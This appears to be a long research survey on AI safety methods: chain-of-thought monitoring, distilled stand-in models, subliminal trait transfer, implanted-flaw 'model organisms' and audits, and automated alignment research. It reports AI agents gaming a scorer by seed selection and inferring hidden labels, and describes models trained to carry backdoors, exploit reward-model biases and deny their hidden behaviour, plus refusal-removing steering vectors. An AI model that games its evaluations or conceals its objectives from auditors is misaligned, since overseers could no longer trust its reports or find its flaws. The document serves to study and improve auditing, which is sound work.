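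The general risk was public knowledge well before Astra. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile and warned that models that reason in internal vectors would limit what a monitor can see, even if training put no pressure on the written reasoning. The size and timing of the change were not public knowledge, because they depended on data, training and design choices that OpenAI keeps private. Even OpenAI, which had this information, had found no material decline in its two reinforcement-learning runs. It now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

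## Distilled models as stand-ins for the systems they copy

One of the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained had learned its reasoning style from DeepSeek-R1. Safety researchers often study such distilled models instead of R1 itself. These models share some of R1's habits, but on one benchmark of risky questions, six of them refused less often than R1 and about as often as comparable models that had not learned from it. How well a distilled model stands in for the original depends on the form of distillation, the model it started from and the behaviour being studied.

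### Three forms of distillation

In the simplest form, the student imitates the teacher's written outputs. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and supervised fine-tuning then minimises

−Σ log p_S(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t,

where p_S is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token yₜ. This takes only text, so anyone with chat access to a model can do it. It can pass on whatever appears in the text, such as a style of reasoning or the wording of refusals, but it conveys rates poorly. If a teacher refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, a single example shows either a refusal or an answer.

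A student can instead be trained to match the teacher's probabilities. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) describes a common version, which minimises the sum of D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S) over the tokens of a fixed text, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's distributions. If the teacher gives 70% to a word that begins a refusal and 30% to one that begins an answer, a single example trains the student on both probabilities. This method can therefore pass on tendencies that rarely appear in the teacher's output. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

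Both methods can train the student entirely on text that it did not write, although in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts. In the most common version, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), each token that the student writes gets the score

A = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token).

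Suppose the student gives a 50% probability to a word that begins harmful instructions, and the teacher gives it 1%. The score is ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.9, so training makes the word less likely. In this way, the teacher can train a student to stop after it has started to comply, which the teacher's own answers would rarely show. But the student gets no scores on how it handles harmful requests unless the prompts include some.

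### R1 and its students

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples of R1's written output, with no reinforcement learning. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documents no such safety training for the distilled models.

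*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with chat models of the same size and family. The table shows the percentage of risky questions that each model refused, answered responsibly (with constructive guidance) or answered harmfully. Each pair lists the ordinary chat model first and R1's student second. R1's own figures are calculated from the study's reported averages with and without R1.

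| Family and size | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 / 59.0 | 49.2 / 47.1 | 15.8 / 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 / 60.5 | 62.2 / 49.0 | 7.1 / 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 / 59.4 | 44.7 / 50.8 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 / 59.4 | 63.7 / 50.5 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 / 62.9 | 63.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 / 55.1 | 50.3 / 53.8 | 6.9 / 3.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 67.6 | 67.2 | 0.7 |

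On average, the students refused 59% of the questions, compared with 61% for the chat models and 68% for R1. They gave responsible answers 51% of the time, which was further from R1's rate of 67% than the chat models were, at 56%. Only the rate of harmful answers moved towards R1's, falling from 5.6% in the chat models to 3.1% in the students. Training on R1's samples did make the students more like each other, although their rates of responsible answers did not settle near R1's. Those rates spanned less than seven points, compared with 19 for the chat models.

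These figures come from one Chinese-language benchmark, and some of the gains in the Llama models may reflect better Chinese. The pairs are also not strict before-and-after comparisons. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used the Instruct versions of the original models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues say the 7B and 8B students started from the non-Instruct versions. If so, those two students never had the refusal training of the models they are compared with, and distillation can't have removed it. R1's advantage may not hold on other tests. In a red-teaming study that Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite, all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against it.

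Models trained on R1's outputs can respond harmfully even when every answer in the training data is safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this to risky patterns in the reasoning before the answers, such as a lack of safety awareness. Filtering out every sample with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

The effects of a safety intervention carried over better than the refusal rates did. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on the same 50,000 or so samples, a mixture of safety instructions and written reasoning. Refusals rose by 13.4 percentage points in R1 and by 7.6 on average in the students. Responsible answers rose by 11.7 points in R1 and 15.2 in the students. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about risky content rose by 20.3 points in R1 and 9.1 in the students. Predictions based on the students would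 have had the right direction for all three changes in R1, but would have underestimated the gains in refusals and accuracy by about half.

The students also share specific habits with each other. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests for which the reasoning determined whether a model refused. In the Llama 8B student, the first sentence of the reasoning was often enough to determine this. When the model began by wondering how someone might commit identity theft, it complied, with an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. When it began by noting that someone was asking how to do so, it refused every time. In the Qwen 7B student, the same two openings produced scores of 1.00 and 0.13. This habit most likely comes from R1's text, although the researchers did not try the openings on R1.

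OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which had reinforcement learning with explicit safety training, usually settled on a refusal more gradually over its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled students may learn the form of deliberation without its full function, and warn that findings about them may not transfer to models with different training. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. Not all distilled models refuse as R1's students do. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from its much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, partly on-policy and without reinforcement learning on the small model, yet Qwen3-8B, like GPT-OSS, had a higher tendency to refuse.

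### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Distillation can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the design described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. This filter removed 23–38% of the data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

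Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open Qwen2.5-7B. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists. The student trained with LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible correction, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights.

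A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. On an input x, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that takes one small gradient step towards those outputs changes its weights by

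η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is η · ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher even when x is a list of numbers, and a liking for cats can come along. A student built on another model has a different J, so nothing guarantees any overlap.

The experiments mostly agree with this account. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's lists named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. An OLMo student trained on a Qwen teacher's lists named it 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. Across three animals and both directions, the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. A teacher that counted letters well answered ordinary, unrelated instructions,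 and a copy of its own base model got better at counting letters after training on the answers. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, but reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

Transfer can occur without a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small Pythia models and counted the students that liked the animal more than every control did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the strongest cases often followed long training that damaged the student's language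 ability.

On-policy distillation depended less on the two models matching. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But the teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference fairly openly, by ranking animal words higher than usual. When the researchers removed animal names from the training loss, almost none of the transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one remained, though some did when teacher and student were the same model. The 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them, and transfer from larger to smaller is what matters for a small stand-in.

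Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can produce the effect but needs far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

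All this suggests that R1's students could have inherited mainly what shows in R1's writing. A disposition that leaves little trace there would probably not transfer at full strength to a Llama or Qwen model, so its absence from the student is weak evidence that R1 lacks it. A bad trait in the student could equally come from the Llama or Qwen model it was trained from. Preferences do transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, but Feng and colleagues' results support the view that subtle traces of the preference remain in the prose, which would make this transfer closer to ordinary imitation.

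### The analog-model proposal

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law that would give researchers closer stand-ins. A laboratory would have to release a small "analog" of a frontier model, with open weights, within one to three months of deploying the model. The analog would closely match the large model's architecture, use the same training data and objectives, and be post-trained by distillation from the large model. It would have 0.5–5% as many parameters, or 8 to 80 billion for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models distilled from R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters are within the size range for R1, but they would not qualify because their architectures and pretraining data differ from R1's.

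Under this proposal, outsiders could develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could then apply them to the large model without revealing its weights. A matching architecture would help with several problems that dense research models leave open, such as expert routing and compressed attention. But the proposal works only if safety methods carry over from small models to large ones, and its main evidence is two 2025 studies of steering vectors.

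A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. A direction from a small model can't simply be copied into a larger one, because the two models represent information in different coordinates. *PRISM* (2026) describes a common solution. Researchers give both models the same harmless inputs and fit a map

h_large ≈ W · h_small + b,

where each h is a model's internal vector for the same input. A steering vector v from the small model then becomes Wv in the large one.

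Oozeer and colleagues used a small neural network as the map. They started with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Upadhyay and colleagues report that a vector transferred from this model cut the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to below 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Vectors found in the larger models themselves gave rates within two percentage points of this. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, transferred vectors usually performed within 5–10% of vectors found in the target model. Oozeer is also one of the proposal's four authors, so the proposal and this study are not independent.

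Lee and colleagues fitted their map on 100,000 random tokens, using the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input or output. Seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as that model's own vectors, over a range of strengths. A vector from GPT-2 Large reduced toxic text from GPT-2 XL by 20–25%, matching GPT-2 XL's own vector. The abstract of their paper, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, limits the similarity to models of the same family, and an analog would be in the same family as the system it copies.

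Two other papers also found that safety-related vectors can transfer between models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), vectors that remove refusals transferred in both directions between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and worked as well as the receiving model's own. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) found that safety vectors from another model consistently improved safety, although by different amounts.

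These results come from models much smaller than frontier systems. Lee and colleagues compared token vectors in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but neither main study used a transferred vector to steer a model larger than 8 billion. The target models were at most about eight times the size of their sources, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog under the proposed limits. Upadhyay and colleagues point to evidence that models' internal representations become more alike as they grow, and that capabilities improve smoothly with size. Neither trend guarantees that a particular safety method will work at frontier scale. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may emerge only at that scale, and they call for continued testing.

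Both studies steered a behaviour that the researchers had already identified, which is different from finding an unknown one. An outsider could use an analog to look for deception in the large model only if the analog were deceptive in the same way. Distillation does not guarantee this. Hidden signals in particular may not transfer the behaviour, because models of different sizes cannot share their initial weights. The analog would also pick up behaviour that the large model learned in long agentic training only to the extent that the distillation prompts elicited it.

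Outsiders could not complete the transfer by themselves, either, because fitting the map requires internal vectors from the large model, which only the laboratory has. The proposal would let more people develop methods, but the public would still rely on the laboratory to apply them and report the results. An analog close enough to help safety researchers could also help attackers develop jailbreaks. Upadhyay and colleagues would allow a delay before release and require a security evaluation. They answer commercial objections mainly by keeping the analog too small to compete with the original.

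Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. That seems far too low, because it allows only 5,700 chip-hours for training from scratch. A dense model of that size would need about 1.4 million chip-hours to train on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens, judging by the training time of Olmo 3 32B. That would cost roughly $3 million at $2 an hour, or $17 million at the price they assume. Even the higher figure is a small part of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs, so money is a weaker objection than the lack of evidence at scale.

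### When the deployed model is also a student

Companies also release distilled models for public use, and research models may match these more closely. Qwen3-8B is one example, and Tang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 in describing how developers train small models on the probabilities of larger ones. Such a model can be about the same size as a research stand-in and may have had no large reinforcement-learning run of its own. Models distilled from R1 could be reasonable stand-ins for a small deployed model that learned by imitating reasoning text, provided the researcher also checks how its starting model behaves.

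These distilled models are a poorer guide to DeepSeek-V4, which learned on-policy from specialists with the same base model. Under those conditions, Tang and colleagues found that some of a teacher's preference could pass to a student even when the most obvious words were left out of the loss. A flaw in one specialist might therefore reach the final model even after the company had removed every visible sign of it from the training text, and testing a Llama model trained on R1's answers would do little to reveal it.

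## Models with an implanted flaw as test cases for auditing

Nobody has a complete list of a deployed model's flaws, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit finds. Researchers therefore plant a known flaw in an open model and check whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Redwood Research names this as one of two ways to show that an alignment assessment is reliable. The other is to check whether the model under assessment could fool the tests. But how well auditing tools work depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. In small models, the usual methods often made the flaw easier to find than a more realistic method did.

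### How researchers plant a flaw

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the versions on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaves this way. One pass through the data with a rank-64 LoRA adapter was enough to implant the behaviour.

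Some of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained a second LoRA correction to make them deny the behaviour. They used either supervised fine-tuning on denials or KTO, a preference method that also trains the model away from examples of confessions. The finished model uses the weights W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, where B₁A₁ produces the behaviour and B₂A₂ makes the model deny it.

In a real pipeline, a flaw could come from a few bad examples among hundreds of thousands of good ones, or from reinforcement learning with a grader that has loopholes. Nobody writes thousands of demonstrations of it. The model also learns many other things at the same time, and more training usually follows.

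This difference matters most for tools that look inside the model. One common method compares the altered model with the original on ordinary text:

d = average over texts x of [h_altered(x) − h_original(x)],

where h is a model's internal vector. The auditor then adds a multiple of d to the altered model's vectors while it writes, and looks for odd themes in the output. Suppose every training example recommends Italian food. The model can partly fit these examples by shifting its vectors towards Italian food on every input, since no example penalises the shift where it doesn't belong. The shift then shows up in d, and a model steered with d may bring up pasta in a bedtime story. In a full pipeline, examples about other subjects would penalise such a shift, and d would also contain everything else the model had learned.

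### The same flaw planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the recipe for making a model organism matters. They made 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about one billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever the subject is food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

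Six of their seven methods train a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, comes closer to a real pipeline. For OLMo, the researchers changed or added preference pairs to favour the quirk, then repeated the model's original DPO stage, which has about 378,000 pairs. The changed or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total.

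A tool might find a quirk more easily because the model shows it more often. To prevent this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions with the same quirk showed it at about the same rate. The table gives results on five OLMo versions with the submarine quirk for one tool, the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the tokens it would predict. The researchers applied it to the differences between the altered and original models on ordinary conversations. The last column shows how much probability went to tokens related to the quirk.

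| Training data | Examples seen | Responses with the quirk | Probability on related tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations alone | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated version showed the quirk most often, but it assigned tokens related to the quirk only a twentieth of the probability that the version trained on conversations alone did.

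Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal vectors in words. A second language model, which had not been given the quirk, then guessed it from the descriptions. The guesses were right 41% of the time on average across the trained versions, but 11% for the integrated ones. Integrated training gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores for both the oracle and steering, with every quirk and both base models. The logit lens did not follow this pattern on the Italian-food quirk.

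Apart from integrated training's low scores, the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the logit lens scores in the table, but in eight comparisons with the oracle it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that even a little unrelated data reliably made quirks harder to find. The idea that other examples penalise a constant shift is therefore at best part of the explanation. Integrated training also used far more examples, a lower learning rate and an earlier checkpoint, any of which could have helped hide the quirk.

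The differences are probably not due to chance, because changing the order of the training data had little effect. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to detect. The researchers trained Gemma students on text from OLMo organisms, and vice versa. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16% on these students, and 6% when the teacher had learned from preference pairs after its normal training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the original training data leaves a trace that students lack because they train only on their teacher's ordinary writing. If so, a flaw that a deployed model acquired through distillation could be harder to find than one in a typical test case. But the study did not test on-policy distillation, the form that DeepSeek-AI uses.

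The tools generally worked better when they could compare the altered model with the original. An outside auditor of a closed system doesn't have the original, and even the developer may not have a version that differs only by the flaw. The study is also limited by its very small models and harmless quirks, and it used integrated training at only one stage of the pipeline. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

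The training recipe also mattered at 70 billion parameters. In AuditBench, an AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then on denials, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Tools that use internal vectors raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but lowered it by 3.8 points on the second. A researcher who tested only the first group would therefore have recommended tools that slightly reduced success on the second. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so differences in strength may explain some of the gap between the groups.

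### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a flaw in a model can also change it in ways unrelated to the flaw. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes two to three weeks of exploratory tests on the AuditBench models, models trained to play characters such as a poet, and models with emergent misalignment.

Most of the models kept nearly all their knowledge, as measured by MMLU, but became considerably worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Almost all of them had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Arcadia scored coherence from 0 to 1, reasoning that useful agents, and most dangerous ones, need coherent preferences. No model organism came close to its original model on every test.

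The most striking failure was in a version of Qwen3-14B that AuditBench's developers had trained to defer to users. It used its reasoning section correctly in 56% of responses, down from 100%. In the rest, it filled the section with junk tokens or left out the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. When the researchers forced it to open a reasoning section, it still seemed able to reason effectively.

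Some models also repeated content from their invented training documents. When Arcadia asked a model trained to flatter users what had inspired the author of a book, it cited PRISM-4 and its habit of giving personalised praise. Across 18,584 outputs from Qwen3-14B models trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, although no system prompt had mentioned either. In a sample of 300 of these outputs, 41% responded to prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. This implies that roughly 3% of all outputs revealed the behaviour when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. If outputs are independent, an auditor who reads 100 of them has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that does this.

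One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, using a new conversation format for Qwen that had no reasoning markers. This probably explains the drop to 56%. The developer added that the benchmark's main results come from Llama, not Qwen. A second commenter had found that training a reasoning model on answers with empty reasoning sections can damage it badly, and could not prevent this when training all the weights of Qwen3-32B. The broken reasoning therefore seems to be a risk of training reasoning models without reasoning, and is little evidence about model organisms trained with it.

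Another critic thought the preference result might reflect a real effect but found the other evidence weak. The critic argued that predicting web text is a poor test for a model trained to be an assistant, and that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. The critic agreed, however, that the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing.

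AuditBench's own checks on Llama also found less damage. Three models retained 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests, although they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. The researchers first had to fix a more serious fault, in which many KTO models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Correcting the data cut the rate of such responses from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst model.

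The criticisms do not account for the leaked training text, which seems to be common. In a comment on Arcadia's post, a small team of independent researchers reported finding similar leakage in many public model organisms outside AuditBench, including models with backdoors. They have the altered model continue many short openings, then rank the resulting passages by how much more predictable each one is under that model than under a trusted reference model. If the altered model gives the tokens of a passage a typical probability of 50% and the reference model gives them 5%, the perplexities are 2 and 20, so the passage ranks near the top. An ordinary sentence has similar perplexity under both models and ranks low.

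The team reports that text revealing the planted behaviour very often appeared among the top 10 or top 100 results, sometimes copied word for word from the training data. In unpublished tests on AuditBench, an auditor with this tool found the behaviour 73% of the time on average. The best tool in the original AuditBench results, which has the model continue varied pieces of raw text, reached 58.0% overall and over 80% on models trained on documents. Part of both tools' success may come from leaked training text. Both might work much less well on a real system, because a flaw that arose in ordinary training would have no invented documents behind it.

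### When an unnatural flaw is good enough

Arcadia accepts that artificial model organisms are useful for testing mitigations. A developer may want to test a mitigation on a flaw more severe than any a real pipeline would produce. If the mitigation works on that flaw, it should also work on milder ones, so the test gives a conservative estimate of its effectiveness even if the flaw is unnatural.

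A conservative test of detection needs a flaw that is hard to find, which is not the same as a flaw that often causes bad behaviour. The submarine models all showed their quirk at similar rates, but the logit lens revealed it clearly in one and barely at all in another. A model that recites its training documents is an easy test, however badly it behaves. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, which makes direct questioning harder, but did not train them to resist tools that read internal vectors.

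When a flaw leaves obvious traces, a tool's failure to find it is more informative than its success. A tool that misses such a flaw is unlikely to find a subtler one, but its success may depend on those traces. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* similarly judges its own deceptive models too artificial for the results to transfer even to today's leading systems.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective model

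In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It is one of the most elaborate model organisms, and its training was meant to imitate the stages of a real pipeline. Three of four human teams discovered its objective in a blind audit. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that outsiders could study a similar model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

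The researchers trained the model in three stages. In the first, which simulated midtraining, they trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. In the second, they generated six answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. In the third, they used more DPO to train the model to conceal the objective when questioned.

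The researchers left five biases out of the DPO data, but the model also learned to exploit those more often. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of specific habits. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit these five biases less often. The researchers suspect that some training examples contained an opportunity to exploit one of the five that the answer didn't take. Training the model to imitate such an answer trains it to pass up the opportunity. DPO trains the model only on the contrast between two answers, so it doesn't have this effect if both answers pass up the opportunity.

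The result resembles a real training pipeline more closely than a single fine-tuning run does, but only partly. The researchers started from a finished model, trained only LoRA adapters, and replaced the original's reinforcement learning with DPO because open-source support for it was limited. They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited biases. However, they ran no blind audit, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped someone who did not know what to look for.

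The two versions also responded differently to the same auditing methods. Having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original Claude model, and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the finished Llama model. The cause is unclear because the base model, the training method and the document format all differed. Still, an auditor who had tested the third-person method only on Llama would have discarded it, even though it sometimes worked on Claude.

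## Training methods found on small models and tried on Claude

In a study published in April 2026, Anthropic took a training method that AI agents had found on a 4-billion-parameter open model and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, with no measurable improvement. In August, a second study reported methods that still worked on somewhat larger open models. It also described an agent that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores. That agent searched for its solution on Claude itself, so only the Sonnet 4 trial tested whether a method found on a small model also works on Claude.

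### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chat responses. The teacher labels the pairs, with many mistakes, and the student learns from those labels. The measure of success is performance gap recovered:

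PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline).

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose these are 60% and 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox and a deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code through a forum.

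The agents didn't have the correct labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but unlimited submissions can inflate even an honest result. If each score has a random error of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good submissions will score about 0.125 too high. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the exact figure of 0.97 doubtful.

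A better test used two new tasks, in which the student judged whether answers to mathematics problems or pieces of code were correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code. These tests were still run on small models, so they give little indication of how the methods would work on Claude.

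### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues ran the Sonnet 4 trial on Anthropic's production training infrastructure, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. Their best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which of the agents' methods was tried on Claude. Anthropic calls it their most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. But the technical write-up by Wen and colleagues identifies it as "EM posterior", which had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78. The write-up is more specific, so the top-scoring method, with a PGR of 0.97, has probably not had a published trial on Claude.

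EM posterior treats the teacher's label as evidence that could be wrong. It first asks the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders, and converts the answers into a probability. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of that kind and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right about 70% of such pairs. Then

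P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

and the method overrules the teacher. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction using the trained student's predictions.

If the untrained student gives A only a 52% chance, the same formula gives 0.32 and the teacher's choice stands. Wen and colleagues report a similar problem in the Sonnet 4 trial, where the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels much, so the method added little to ordinary training on those labels.

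Anthropic cautions that the trial covered one idea and scored responses in a simple way, by asking the model for a single-token choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to whole responses, might have revealed stronger preferences. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, which is plausible but untested. The half-point gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the gap between baseline and ceiling on Sonnet 4. It would close 2.5% of a 20-point gap but 25% of a two-point gap.

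Searching on small models can also miss methods that would work on large ones. Ideas that used reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed in this study because the models were too weak. Wen and colleagues think such ideas might succeed on more capable models.

### Ten failures and somewhat larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used more tests than the first study. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing) and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods,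 trained the model for about 30 minutes per method on one chip, and compared scores. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model.

Like PGR, the score on each benchmark is the share of a gap that a method closes, here the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero overall, although its ordinary average is 53%. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

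Using several benchmarks made a large difference. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

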